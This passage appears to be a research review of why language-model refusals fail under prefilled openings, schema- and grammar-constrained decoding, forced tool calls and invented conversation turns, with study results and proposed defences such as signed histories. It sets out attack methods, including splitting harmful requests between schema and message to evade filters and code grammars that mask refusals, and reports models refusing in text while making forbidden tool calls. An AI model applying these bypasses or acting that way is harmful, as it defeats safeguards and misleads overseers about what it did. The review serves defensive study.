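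Other training methods produce different patterns. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the request before deciding whether to answer. Its divergence from a version without the safety training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, instead of clustering at the first tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high, sustained divergence from the base model after safety training that relies on the model's written reasoning. Qi and colleagues also extended the effect of safety training to later tokens by training on replies that start badly and then recover. Shallow alignment therefore results from how developers trained particular models and is not a necessary property of language models.

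### Where refusal fails inside the model

Comparing output probabilities shows where in a reply the training had its effect, but not what happens inside a model that complies. Kwon, an independent researcher, studied the latter in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), using four small open-weight models from three families and repeating parts of the work on two larger ones. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard test set, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The prefill was a three-word agreement to the request. The models always chose the most likely next token, and Kwon counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

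| Model | Parameters | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 100% | 15% |

The result held across six agreeable openings, with refusals falling from 100% to between 0% and 37%, and to 7% or less for most of them. Kwon also examined 50 longer replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, each 200 tokens long, and only two were refusals. If Qwen had the toy model's constant 2% chance of refusing at each token, about 49 of the 50 would have been refusals, so its actual chance after the prefill was evidently far smaller.

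**The harm signal.** Kwon next tested whether the models had failed to detect that the requests were harmful. Kwon trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to separate harmful from harmless requests using a model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probe scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). On each of the four small models, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99% of the time. The harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under the prefill averaged 0.975, against 0.055 for harmless ones. A model can comply with a request despite a high harm score because, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports, models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it.

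To check whether the probe was detecting only alarming words, Kwon scored harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). These averaged 0.21, while unsafe requests from the same test set averaged 0.49. The probe therefore responded to more than vocabulary, but its scores were much less decisive on harmful requests worded differently from those in its training set.

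The models' design partly guarantees that the harm signal survives the prefill. In these models, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prefill comes after the prompt, so it cannot change the hidden state at the prompt's last token, which Kwon notes is bit-for-bit identical with and without the attack. A classifier that reads only the request is unaffected for the same reason. The experiment therefore could not have shown that the prefill erased the signal at the prompt, though it could have shown that the models never built a strong one.

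When Kwon used a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. Requests with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer of the model, compared with 50% by chance. With only 70 requests, this is moderate evidence that the signal influences whether the model refuses and that a strong prefill outweighs it.

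Yang and colleagues also followed the harm and refusal signals through the prefill and into the text the model wrote afterwards. Both weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level of harmless requests, while the harm signal remained detectable. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks in the prompt rather than prefills and found a related mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The harm signal was present while the models wrote harmful text, even after some attacks had suppressed it in the prompt, but the refusal signal returned too late to change the reply.

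To find out where the refusal fails, Kwon restored the harm signal at chosen positions in the reply by adding a fixed amount to the hidden state along the direction in which the probe's harm score rises. The tests covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens, on 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the signal over the first half of this stretch raised refusals from 3% to 42%, about the same as adding it everywhere (41%). Adding it over the second half raised them to only 6%, even at double strength.

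In a further check, Kwon added the signal only to the tokens the model had generated, not to the prefill, and refusals reached 3% at most. The signal is therefore critical in the prefill. Adding it to the tokens just after the prefill strengthens the effect but cannot produce it alone.

The controls also weakened some of the claims. Replacing the hidden state at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful requests brought refusals back to 100%, but so did an average taken from harmless requests. Almost any such disruption made the model drop the prefill and refuse, so Kwon discarded the result as evidence that harm information had been missing. The gentler method passed its control only partly. In a related test, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of equal size restored 14% on average.

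Kwon obtained a larger effect by using the whole internal difference between a model that refuses and one that complies. Kwon measured this difference on 260 requests and added it early in the replies to 100 others. This brought refusals back to 74%, while a random change of the same size brought back none. A similar test on Phi-3-mini gave 69%.

**The base-model control.** These results could mean that the prefill switches off a mechanism that safety training built, or that the model is just continuing the text, as any language model would. To distinguish between these explanations, Kwon interfered with attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

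Cutting the attention from the early generated tokens to the prefill raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt resulted in a rate of 1%, and making the cut later in the reply resulted in 4%. Kwon then repeated the cut on the base version of the model, which had no safety training and so no refusal behavior to recover.

| Base model | Harmful content after the prefill | With attention to the prefill cut | With equal attention cut elsewhere |
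|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the opening in the same way as the chat model. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through ordinary continuation, and that safety training determines what the model does instead when the prefill's influence is removed. A small part of the effect was specific to safety training. When removing the prefill's influence made continued compliance less likely, the chat model moved about 24% of the lost probability to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% for the base model.

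### How far ordinary continuation explains the effect

The base-model control supports Kwon's conclusion but does not settle it. Any language model will probably continue a sentence differently if it loses access to that sentence. The control shows that the chat model shares this dependence, but not how much else the prefill does to a model with safety training. Cutting attention to the prefill also restored refusals for only about a quarter of the requests, so most of the compliance persisted by other routes. Kwon tested one of these routes, the layers that process each position separately, and found that it also operated in the base model. On the 7B chat model, the same cut reduced harmful content but did not bring refusals back. Ordinary continuation explains most of what Kwon could trace, but it may not explain most of the prefill's effect.

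Another of Kwon's tests supports this account more simply. The user made a harmful request, but the supplied opening agreed to write a poem. The model almost never refused, and none of its replies contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the usual prefill. Agreement alone was enough to prevent a refusal, and the model then continued whatever the opening had started. Qi and colleagues tested the reverse case by starting base models' replies with an apology, and their results fit the same account, as do the next-word probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured. Because the three teams used different methods and partly different models, their matching results are stronger evidence than the attention experiment alone.

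Scoring refusals by matching phrases did not inflate the main result. In the sample of 50 longer replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 had no refusal, and Kwon judged that 45 of those had real harmful content. The phrase list probably understated the effect of restoring the harm signal, because many replies in that experiment avoided the request without using a stock refusal. However, Kwon made all of these judgements alone and ran the full set of internal experiments on only two models, neither with more than 3.8 billion parameters. The two larger models in the study kept more of their refusals under the prefill, which could reflect their size or their training.

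*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides behavioural evidence from more capable systems, using much longer prefills taken from harmful answers. A 25-token prefill cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% on several open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 continued to refuse after longer prefills, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. Refusals returned when the researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant turn partway through the harmful reply. With the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after a 500-token prefill.

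The harmful text was still in the model's context when it refused. The only change was that the model was now starting a turn, where it had been trained to refuse, instead of continuing an answer. We would expect this if the prefill had moved the model past the point where it usually refuses without damaging its ability to refuse. The result does not show whether larger models comply for the same internal reasons as Kwon's small ones.

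*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how uncertain chat models were about the next token when continuing their own text and when continuing text from other models. At about 2 billion parameters there was essentially no difference. The gap grew with size, and at about 70 billion the models were clearly more certain after their own words. A large model's predictions therefore depend partly on whether it wrote the opening, which is not true of models the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Wang and colleagues found that this can also affect the answer. On harmless questions of taste, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes abandoned an opening that contradicted its usual preference and returned to its usual answer.

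## Structured output and forced tool calls, 2024 to 2026

A required format restricts the whole reply, not just its first words as a prefill does. Since 2024, developers have been able to make hosted models' output match a schema exactly, and researchers have found that many models answer more harmful requests when they must do so. Function calling can have a similar effect. The model writes the arguments for a function, such as the city for a weather lookup, and the developer's program runs the function. Some APIs also let developers force the call, which removes the model's option of declining in text.

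### From a schema to a mask

Developers need exact formats because other programs read the replies. A calendar program that expects a name, a date and a list of guests may fail if the model puts a friendly sentence before them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time in the company's tests, and that constrained decoding raised the figure to 100%.

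The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which sequences of characters are valid. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe structures nested to any depth, such as brackets within brackets. Before the model produces each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply and masks the rest by setting their logits to minus infinity. The valid tokens change as the reply grows. For example, an opening curly bracket is valid at the start of a JSON record but not halfway through a field name.

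Because exp(−∞) is zero, a masked token can never appear. The probabilities of the permitted tokens then grow in proportion until they sum to one:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over all permitted tokens j)

Suppose a program asks a model whether a front door should be green or blue, and accepts only those two words. The model has learned not to give opinions on decoration. It gives a probability of 0.90 to declining, 0.001 to "green" and 0.003 to "blue", and spreads the remaining 0.096 over other openings that the format also excludes. The permitted options add up to 0.004, so

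P′(green) = 0.001 / 0.004 = 25%

P′(blue) = 0.003 / 0.004 = 75%

The mask keeps the three-to-one ratio between the colours and discards everything else. The program receives the word "blue" with no sign that the model would have declined nine times in ten.

A mask is much stronger than a logit bias because it changes at every step and excludes any refusal that does not fit the format, however the model words it.

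Whether the model can still decline depends on the format. If the program also accepted "neither", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.016, the permitted answers would have a total probability of 0.020 and the model would answer "neither" 80% of the time. A free-text field can also hold a refusal. If the format has no place for one, the model cannot express a refusal, even though its parameters and its response to the request have not changed.

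The schema creates a separate problem for filters. The developer writes its field names, descriptions and lists of permitted values, and a filter that reads only the user's message will miss anything harmful in them. A schema can also force the model to write particular words, which then become part of the text it continues. This works like a prefill, except that the fixed words can appear anywhere in the reply.

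### Requests hidden in the schema

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether a schema could carry harmful requests past refusals and filters. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and took its requests from five standard test sets. The user's message always looked harmless. In one version of the attack, the schema contained the whole request. In the other, the researchers split the request between the schema and the message so that neither part looked harmful alone. GPT-4o judged the results. An attempt counted as a success only if no filter flagged it and the reply contained specific harmful content.

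The results for GPT-4o on AdvBench show how the two versions differ. The filter in the last column is Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier run on the schema.

| How GPT-4o received the request | Success without a schema filter | Success with a schema filter |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in the message | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Whole, in the schema | 100% | 3.4% |
| Divided between schema and message | 99.8% | 98.1% |

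Across three hosted models and all five test sets, the version with the whole request in the schema succeeded 95.8% of the time without the filter and 7.9% with it. A filter that reads the schema therefore stops most of these attempts, but dividing the request defeated it. Without a filter, the divided version had average success rates between 94.3% and 99.5% on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

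The researchers then had GPT-4o read the schema and the message together before the request reached the model. It detected only about a quarter of the divided requests, which left a success rate of 75.8%. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which attacks through the message alone, fell from 96.0% to 26.0% under the best message filter. The comparison is only approximate because the two attacks faced different filters. The researchers also calculated the filtered success rates by multiplying the unfiltered rate by the share of requests the filter missed. This assumes that the filter is no better at catching requests that would have succeeded than those that would have failed.

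These comparisons do not separate the effect of the mask from the effect of scattering the request, because a model that can reassemble a scattered request might also answer it in ordinary text. A smaller experiment on Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model from Microsoft, shows the format's own effect more clearly. The researchers tracked the model's probabilities as they added one technique after another. Asking for JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal. Forcing the request and an agreeable phrase into the reply eliminated outright refusals, but safe continuations remained very likely. Harmful continuations became the most likely only after the researchers added further techniques.

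*When Grammar Guides the Attack* also includes a test of Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful internal states while the model is writing. On 50 requests to Llama 3 8B, the method cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo from 82% to 6%, and that of the version with the whole request in the schema from 84% to 32%. With the two attacks combined, 78% of attempts still succeeded. For ordinary structured output, the defence never lowered the share of valid replies by more than two percentage points.

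The researchers propose four kinds of defence:

- cheap checks for schemas that look unusual or don't match the message
- a full audit of the schema's content
- training of the Circuit Breakers type
- a decoder that keeps refusal tokens available under every grammar.

Only the last of these restores the option to decline, which the mask removes. In the front door example, declining, with its probability of 0.90, would be permitted again, and the model would decline 99.6% of the time. This would not help when a harmful request is split into parts and the model fails to recognise the harm.

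The team informed OpenAI and Google in early 2025 but could not see what either company changed internally. GPT-5, released later that year, was still vulnerable in the team's tests. The team left out Claude because Anthropic's API did not then offer decoding constrained by a schema. The API now offers structured outputs, which Anthropic recommends as a replacement for prefilling, but the study did not test them.

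### Why an ordinary code grammar can be enough

A filter may be able to detect a harmful request inside a schema. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, obtained a similar effect with a standard Python grammar, which contains nothing harmful to detect. They requested malicious programs in plain words and required the reply to be valid code.

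The grammar blocks refusals because they are normally written as sentences, which are not valid programs. If a model starts to write "I cannot help with that", the mask permits "I", which could be the name of a variable, but no valid program continues with "cannot". The mask removes that word as it would a misplaced bracket, and the model has to continue with something else, such as an equals sign.

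When the required output format rules out a written apology, the model's output depends on the probabilities it gives to different programs. Developers usually train models to refuse in sentences. That training makes an apology much more likely than any program, but may do little to make a harmless program more likely than the one the user asked for. The requested program is then often the most likely continuation.

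Zhang, Lu and Li tested ten models on 502 requests from two collections, RMCBench and MalwareBench. They ran five models themselves and reached the other five through commercial APIs. A judge model rated whether each reply was harmful and, as a stricter test, whether the code did what the request asked. Its ratings matched human ratings on 87% and 85%, respectively, of a sample of 100 replies.

| Average over five models | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, Python grammar | Does what was asked, no grammar | Does what was asked, Python grammar |
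|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Reached through an API | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The models that the researchers ran locally answered more than half of the requests without the grammar, so it had less room to raise their rates. The increases varied widely among the API models. On RMCBench, GPT-5's rate rose from 32.1% to 55.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7's from 20.3% to 85.5%. The strongest of the six other jailbreak methods tested, which was designed for code, raised the API models' average by about 18 percentage points, compared with 45 for the grammar. One of the weaker methods also used constrained decoding, but it needed a separate grammar for each request. In a smaller test on two models, grammars for C++ and Java had about the same effect as the Python grammar.

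Forcing a model to write code when it would otherwise have refused can produce poor code. On MalwareBench, the grammar raised the share of Llama 3 8B's replies rated harmful from 48.7% to 70.1%, but the share that did what was requested fell from 34.0% to 27.0%.

A model can still decline under a code grammar by writing a program that contains only a refusal in a comment or a statement that does nothing. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often wrote do-nothing statements, which helps to explain their lower rates. But a safe reply that always takes the same form is easy to exclude. When the researchers changed the grammar to exclude these statements, GPT-5's rate on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

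Their proposed defence is to teach models many safe replies in code. They trained three models to prefer a written refusal to an unrelated, harmless program, and the harmless program to a harmful one. The model should refuse in words when it can write ordinary text, and write harmless code when a grammar restricts its output to code. A second set of models received the same training with written refusals only.

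| Harmful replies from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | No grammar | Python grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4% | 83.1% |
| Trained on written refusals only | 5.4% | 77.4% |
| Trained on written refusals and harmless code | 2.1% | 5.6% |

The middle row best supports the researchers' explanation. Training that model on written refusals worked well when it could write sentences and hardly at all when it could not. The contrast was weaker for the other two models. The same training reduced their harmful replies under the grammar from 84.3% to 45.5% and from 66.7% to 46.6%, so some of what they learned from written refusals evidently carried over to code.

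To test the defence further, the researchers let another model revise the grammar up to ten times in response to what the defended model wrote. None of the three defended models gave harmful replies more than 13% of the time on either collection. After the training, Llama 3 8B solved 46.9% of ordinary programming problems at the first attempt, down from 53.7%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell less, from 68.6% to 66.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's improved slightly.

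### Refusals in chat and in tool calls

Researchers had already seen a similar gap in function calling. A function's argument can hold long text, so a model can put into it an answer it would refuse to give in chat. In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) described a function whose argument called for harmful text and forced six models to call it on 50 requests from AdvBench. With up to five tries per request, the models produced harmful arguments for 86% to 100% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4.

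The researchers then ran one test in which the model could choose whether to call the function, and another in which they sent the same text as an ordinary chat message.

| Model | Forced call | Model chooses whether to call | Same text in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

Forcing the call accounts for most of the effect, since all three rates fell by more than half when the model could choose whether to make the call. But about a third of the requests still succeeded on Claude and Gemini, far more than in chat. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers had given function calls less safety training than conversation. GPT-4o does not fit this pattern, because it produced harmful text less often with a free choice than in chat. Google's safety filter, which had blocked about a third of the requests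 in two other attacks, did not act on the function arguments.

Wu and colleagues considered several defences, including safety training for function calls, filters on the arguments and an end to forced calls. They noted that without forced calls, developers would have to write more precise prompts to make sure a function ran. They tested one defence, a short safety instruction at the end of the function's description, which cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 10% on four models. An attacker who writes the description can leave the instruction out, so the provider would have to insert it.

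These models date from 2023 and 2024, but later work has found that newer models can still refuse in text while making a forbidden tool call, even when they are free not to call a tool. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six newer models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and law, and requested actions that each field's rules forbade. Most of the requests used jailbreak wording. They counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden call and also refused in its final message. With a neutral system message, this happened in 21% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in 2% to 8% with the other models. When the system message encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

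Because only the final message counted, some of these models may have looked up a record, recognised the problem and then declined to pass the record on. That is less serious than refusing a request while also carrying it out, but declining afterwards does not prevent harm if the call itself sends money. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that they could not always tell which had happened. They also caution against giving Claude's lead too much weight. Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under the neutral message, against 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tool at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, every model stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time.

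*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) paired each harmful chat request with versions that offered tools. Five open-weight models made unsafe tool calls for between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. A system message that stressed safety lowered this rate for every model. With that message, the rate for Gemma 3 27B was 3%, compared with 25% under a neutral message, but the rate for Qwen3-14B was still 39%.

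Gupta and colleagues also measured the refusal signal inside the models. It was weaker with tools than in chat on four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call on all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls on four models, mostly by making them stop calling tools. It removed 90% on the fifth, Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. The weakened signal therefore explains only some of the unsafe calls. The wording of the requests may also contribute, since only the versions with tools named the tools to use.

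*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which training on written refusals also reduced harmful tool calls for three combinations of model and training method, without harming the ordinary behaviour that the researchers tested. Two other models stopped calling tools even for harmless requests, and another repeated the tokens that begin a call. As with the code grammar, safety training in text sometimes carries over to another form of output, but developers cannot rely on it.

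### Refusal fields, schema limits and forced calls

When OpenAI introduced structured outputs in August 2024, it included a way for the model to refuse even if the developer's schema has no place for a refusal. A reply can carry a separate refusal value, which the developer's program can check, and a reply that refuses does not have to match the schema. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists explicit refusals among the feature's benefits.

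The refusal value only helps if the model uses it. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched with this feature answered nearly every hidden request in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement when in a reply the model can switch from the format to a refusal. If it can switch only at the start, harmful words that the schema inserts later would come too late to trigger a refusal, but that is a guess.

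Providers also limit the schemas they accept. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, quotes an early limit of 100 properties and five levels of nesting. For OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure service, the vendor guide *How to use Structured Outputs with Azure OpenAI LLMs* also lists limits of 500 listed values and 15,000 characters for names and values combined. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a user quotes Google documentation that warns that the Gemini API may reject very large or deeply nested schemas but gives no exact figures.

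OpenAI attributes its restrictions to performance and technical reasons, not safety, and the restrictions would do little against the attacks in these studies. At about six characters per word, a 15,000-character limit allows some 2,500 words, while a harmful request may need only one sentence. A size limit also would not stop attacks that use a standard code grammar, which blocks refusals without containing any request. A provider could catch some harmful results by running a classifier on the finished output.

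According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model returns an error if a developer tries to force it to call a tool, whether a specific one or one of the model's choosing. The same applies to Claude Fable 5.1. Developers can still let the model decide whether to call a tool, or switch tools off. They can also keep strict schemas for tool arguments, or use structured outputs when they need valid JSON. If they want the model to use a tool, Anthropic advises them to explain in the prompt when the tool applies.

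Wu and colleagues had suggested this restriction two years earlier. A model that can choose between a tool call and ordinary text can decline before the schema for the tool's arguments takes effect. But Anthropic does not give a safety reason for the change. It announced at the same time that developers can no longer switch off the model's reasoning. The reason may be that forced calls were hard to combine with reasoning that is always on, but Anthropic does not say this either.

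## Edited conversation histories, 2025 to 2026

An edited history contains complete assistant turns that the model did not write. Unlike a prefill, it ends with a message from the user, so the model still writes its whole reply. In 2025, two Microsoft researchers found that one invented exchange could get restricted content from nearly all of the 18 models they tested. Providers cannot simply forbid the practice because developers rewrite conversations for many ordinary reasons.

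### What an invented turn changes

Suppose a program sends a model three messages. In the first, a user asks for the capital of Australia. The second is marked as the assistant's and answers "Sydney". In the third, the user asks how many people live there. The model never wrote "Sydney", and would almost certainly have written "Canberra". But the program supplies the history, and the markers don't show who wrote each message, so the model may either correct the mistake or give Sydney's population.

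If x₁ and x₂ are the user's messages and a₁ is the invented turn, the model draws its reply y from

P(y | x₁, a₁, x₂)

The chance that the model would have written a₁ itself does not appear in the formula.

An invented assistant turn can make the model more likely to agree, but unlike a prefill, it does not fix the first words of the reply. The toy model that declines requests for poems had a logit of 0 for "Sure" and 4 for "Sorry", so it agreed 1.8% of the time. If the history contains a limerick in an assistant turn, the logits might be 2 and 1, and the model would agree about 73% of the time.

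An edited history should therefore be weaker than prefilling, and Anthropic calls prefilling the more powerful method. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also restored most of Claude Sonnet 4's refusals by starting a new assistant turn after harmful text, and a model given an edited history always replies in a new turn.

An invented assistant turn can also move the request out of the user's message. If the invented turn offers a limerick about a heron, the user can reply "Yes, please", which contains nothing to refuse. Refusal training mostly uses examples in which the user states the request, so it may not cover this case well. This is a plausible explanation for the method's success, but the Microsoft study did not test it.

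### Why developers rewrite conversations

Developers most often edit a conversation's history to shorten it. With a stateless API, each request resends the whole conversation. If every exchange adds 500 tokens, the hundredth request contains 50,000, and the hundred requests together contain about 2.5 million. A program that keeps only the last ten exchanges and a 500-token summary sends at most 5,500 tokens per request, or 550,000 in all. The model then works from an incomplete record in which a summary replaces some of what it wrote.

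Developers also edit the record to correct mistakes. If a bookshop's assistant tells a customer that the shop closes at six when it closes at five, the developer may correct the time so that the model does not repeat the error. Others write sample exchanges. A developer who wants one-line answers can put three invented questions with one-line answers before the real question, and the model will usually answer it in one line too.

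Conversations also move between models, because one is cheaper, newer or available when another is not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that when certain safety classifiers block a request to Fable 5 in the company's apps, an Opus model answers instead. The Opus model then continues a conversation in which Fable 5 wrote the earlier replies.

In all these cases, the model receives assistant turns that differ from what it wrote. A provider that checks only who wrote the turns cannot distinguish a harmless edit, such as a corrected closing time, from an attack.

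### One invented exchange

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the Context Compliance Attack, which uses an invented exchange where the model appears to have already discussed a sensitive subject and offered to go further. The user's last message only has to accept the offer. Unlike many earlier jailbreaks, the attack needs neither an automated search for a prompt nor a long, carefully built one.

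The 18 models included Claude Sonnet 3.7, several of OpenAI's GPT and reasoning models, two versions of Gemini, and open-weight models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen, Yi and DeepSeek families. The researchers set each model 11 tasks, one for each category of content, from drug synthesis and ransomware to a profane rant about inflation. They ran each task five times and counted a success if any try produced the restricted content. They checked every output by hand, which avoids the errors of judging by keyword.

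All the models except Llama 2 were vulnerable, and most of the tasks that succeeded did so on the first try. Explicit sexual content was the hardest to obtain and took up to five tries on some models.

The study is better evidence of how widespread the weakness was than of how strong it was. Counting the best of five tries raises the figures, but the many first-try successes suggest that repetition was not the main reason the method worked. More seriously, Russinovich and Salem did not report how the models answered the same requests without the invented exchange. This hardly matters for ransomware, but some models might have written the rant or the fight scene, another of the tasks, if asked directly. Eleven tasks are also too few to rank the models.

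Llama 2 resisted edited conversation histories, even though Qi and colleagues had overcome many of its refusals with a short prefill. The contrast fits the idea that a new turn gives the model another chance to refuse, although the two studies used different requests and judges. Llama 2 was also the oldest model in the Microsoft test, so newer training had not brought better protection. It opens nearly every refusal with the same few words, which may have helped it, but that is a guess.

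Russinovich and Salem blame the design of the interface. Providers chose stateless APIs because they are efficient and easy to scale, but a stateless API accepts whatever history the client sends, so anyone can submit an invented turn. The model's training must matter too, because Llama 2 refused after receiving the same kind of history.

The researchers also noticed that after a model gave restricted information on one topic, it became more likely to give related details, but they published no figures for this. If the effect is real, checking that the model wrote the replies in its history offers limited protection, because in these cases the model did write the harmful reply.

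### Storing or signing the conversation

Russinovich and Salem proposed two remedies for hosted models but tested neither. One is for the provider to keep the conversation on its own servers, so the client sends only the new message and cannot alter earlier turns. They point out that storing every user's conversations would be expensive. It would also rule out customers who do not want the provider to keep their data.

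The cheaper remedy is to sign each of the model's replies cryptographically. The provider computes a code from the reply and a secret key, and returns the code with the reply. The client sends both back with the next request, and the provider checks that they still match. If someone has changed "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the reply, the check fails and the provider can reject the request.

A separate code for each reply would leave a loophole. A user could take a genuine "Yes, that's safe to drink" from a conversation about tap water and place it after a question about sea water. To prevent this, each code has to depend on everything that came before:

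cₙ = S(key, cₙ₋₁, uₙ, aₙ)

Here S is the signing function, uₙ is the user's latest message, aₙ is the model's reply, and cₙ₋₁ is the previous code. Changing any early message then invalidates every later code. A narrower check, on models' hidden reasoning, came into use in August 2026.

Applied strictly, both remedies would interfere with the ordinary uses of an edited history.

| What the developer wants to do | If the provider holds the history | If the provider requires signatures |
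|---|---|---|
| Drop or summarise old turns | Only the provider can do it | The remaining codes no longer match |
| Correct a mistake in a reply | Impossible without an editing function | The corrected reply fails the check |
| Add invented sample answers | Impossible without an import function | The samples have no valid codes |
| Continue with another company's model | The developer must export and import the record | The new company cannot verify the old codes |

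A provider could restore some of these uses with its own tools, such as by shortening a conversation itself and signing the result. But every editing or import function it adds reopens part of the gap. The provider could also accept unsigned turns but label them in the template as the developer's text. This would help only if it trained the model to give such turns less weight when a request is harmful, but still imitate them when they are sample answers.

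Neither remedy suits open-weight models. Russinovich and Salem suggest changing the model itself so that it rejects any history without a valid signature. This seems hard to enforce on a user's own computer, because the software that signs the model's replies must also run there. The user could make it sign invented replies or remove the check.

### Stored conversations and editable replies

Consumer chat products commonly keep the conversation on the company's servers. The user can often reword an earlier message or ask for a different reply, but the model still writes the assistant's side. To insert an invented assistant turn, a user would have to paste it into their own message, where the chat template marks it as the user's text. The model might still follow it.

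A user can regenerate a reply until the model agrees to something it usually refuses, then continue the conversation from that reply. A signature check on the stored history would still pass, because the model wrote the reply.

The simplest way to edit a conversation history requires no code. Many programs for running open-weight models let the user edit the model's replies on screen. A novelist can use this to fix one sentence of a story and have the model continue from the corrected version.

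OpenAI's stored conversations for developers fall between these cases. The company stores the record, but developers can write the opening messages, including the assistant's. To prevent invented turns, a provider has to control both how the conversation begins and where it is stored.

### The audit of Claude Mythos 5

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which tests how its models respond to invented conversation turns as part of a wider behavioural audit. Its June 2026 system card covers Claude Mythos 5, which it released only to vetted partners. Fable 5, the version for general use, is the same model with additional safeguards. Most of the audit tested the model without those safeguards.

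Anthropic ran about 2,900 investigations of each model in the comparison. In each one, another AI model acted as the investigator and worked from one of about 1,450 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. The investigator could write the system message, play the user, simulate tools, insert assistant turns, and rewind the conversation to try something else. Two models investigated each scenario: Mythos 5 itself, and a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and expected to be especially good at drawing out misuse. A third model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the transcripts and scored the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures.

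One measure, full-turn prefill susceptibility, covers concerning behaviour after the investigator has inserted harmful turns as if the tested model had written them. Anthropic distinguishes this from ordinary prefilling, which it calls partial-turn prefill. The judge gave a score only when the investigator had used a prefill, so this measure probably excludes some of the 2,900 investigations.

On resistance to invented conversation histories, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model, and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Its overall resistance to misuse was comparable to that of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much better than Sonnet 4.6's. A model can therefore resist misuse as well as its peers overall and still be easier to mislead with an invented history, a weakness that testing only direct requests would miss.

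The judge's scores combine how often a model behaved badly with how serious the behaviour was, and the investigator decided what to insert and could adapt to the model's replies, so the scores are not attack success rates. Anthropic warns that their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios and that they are useful mainly for comparing models. The comparisons look fairly reliable, because switching investigators never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it.

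The ranking covers only Claude models. To compare them with other companies' models, the system card uses Petri, an open-source tool that runs similar audits with a smaller, public set of 173 scenarios. Mythos 5 did well on nearly all six Petri measures in the card, but none of them covers prefill susceptibility, so they cannot show whether Claude models are easier or harder to mislead with an edited history than GPT or Gemini models.

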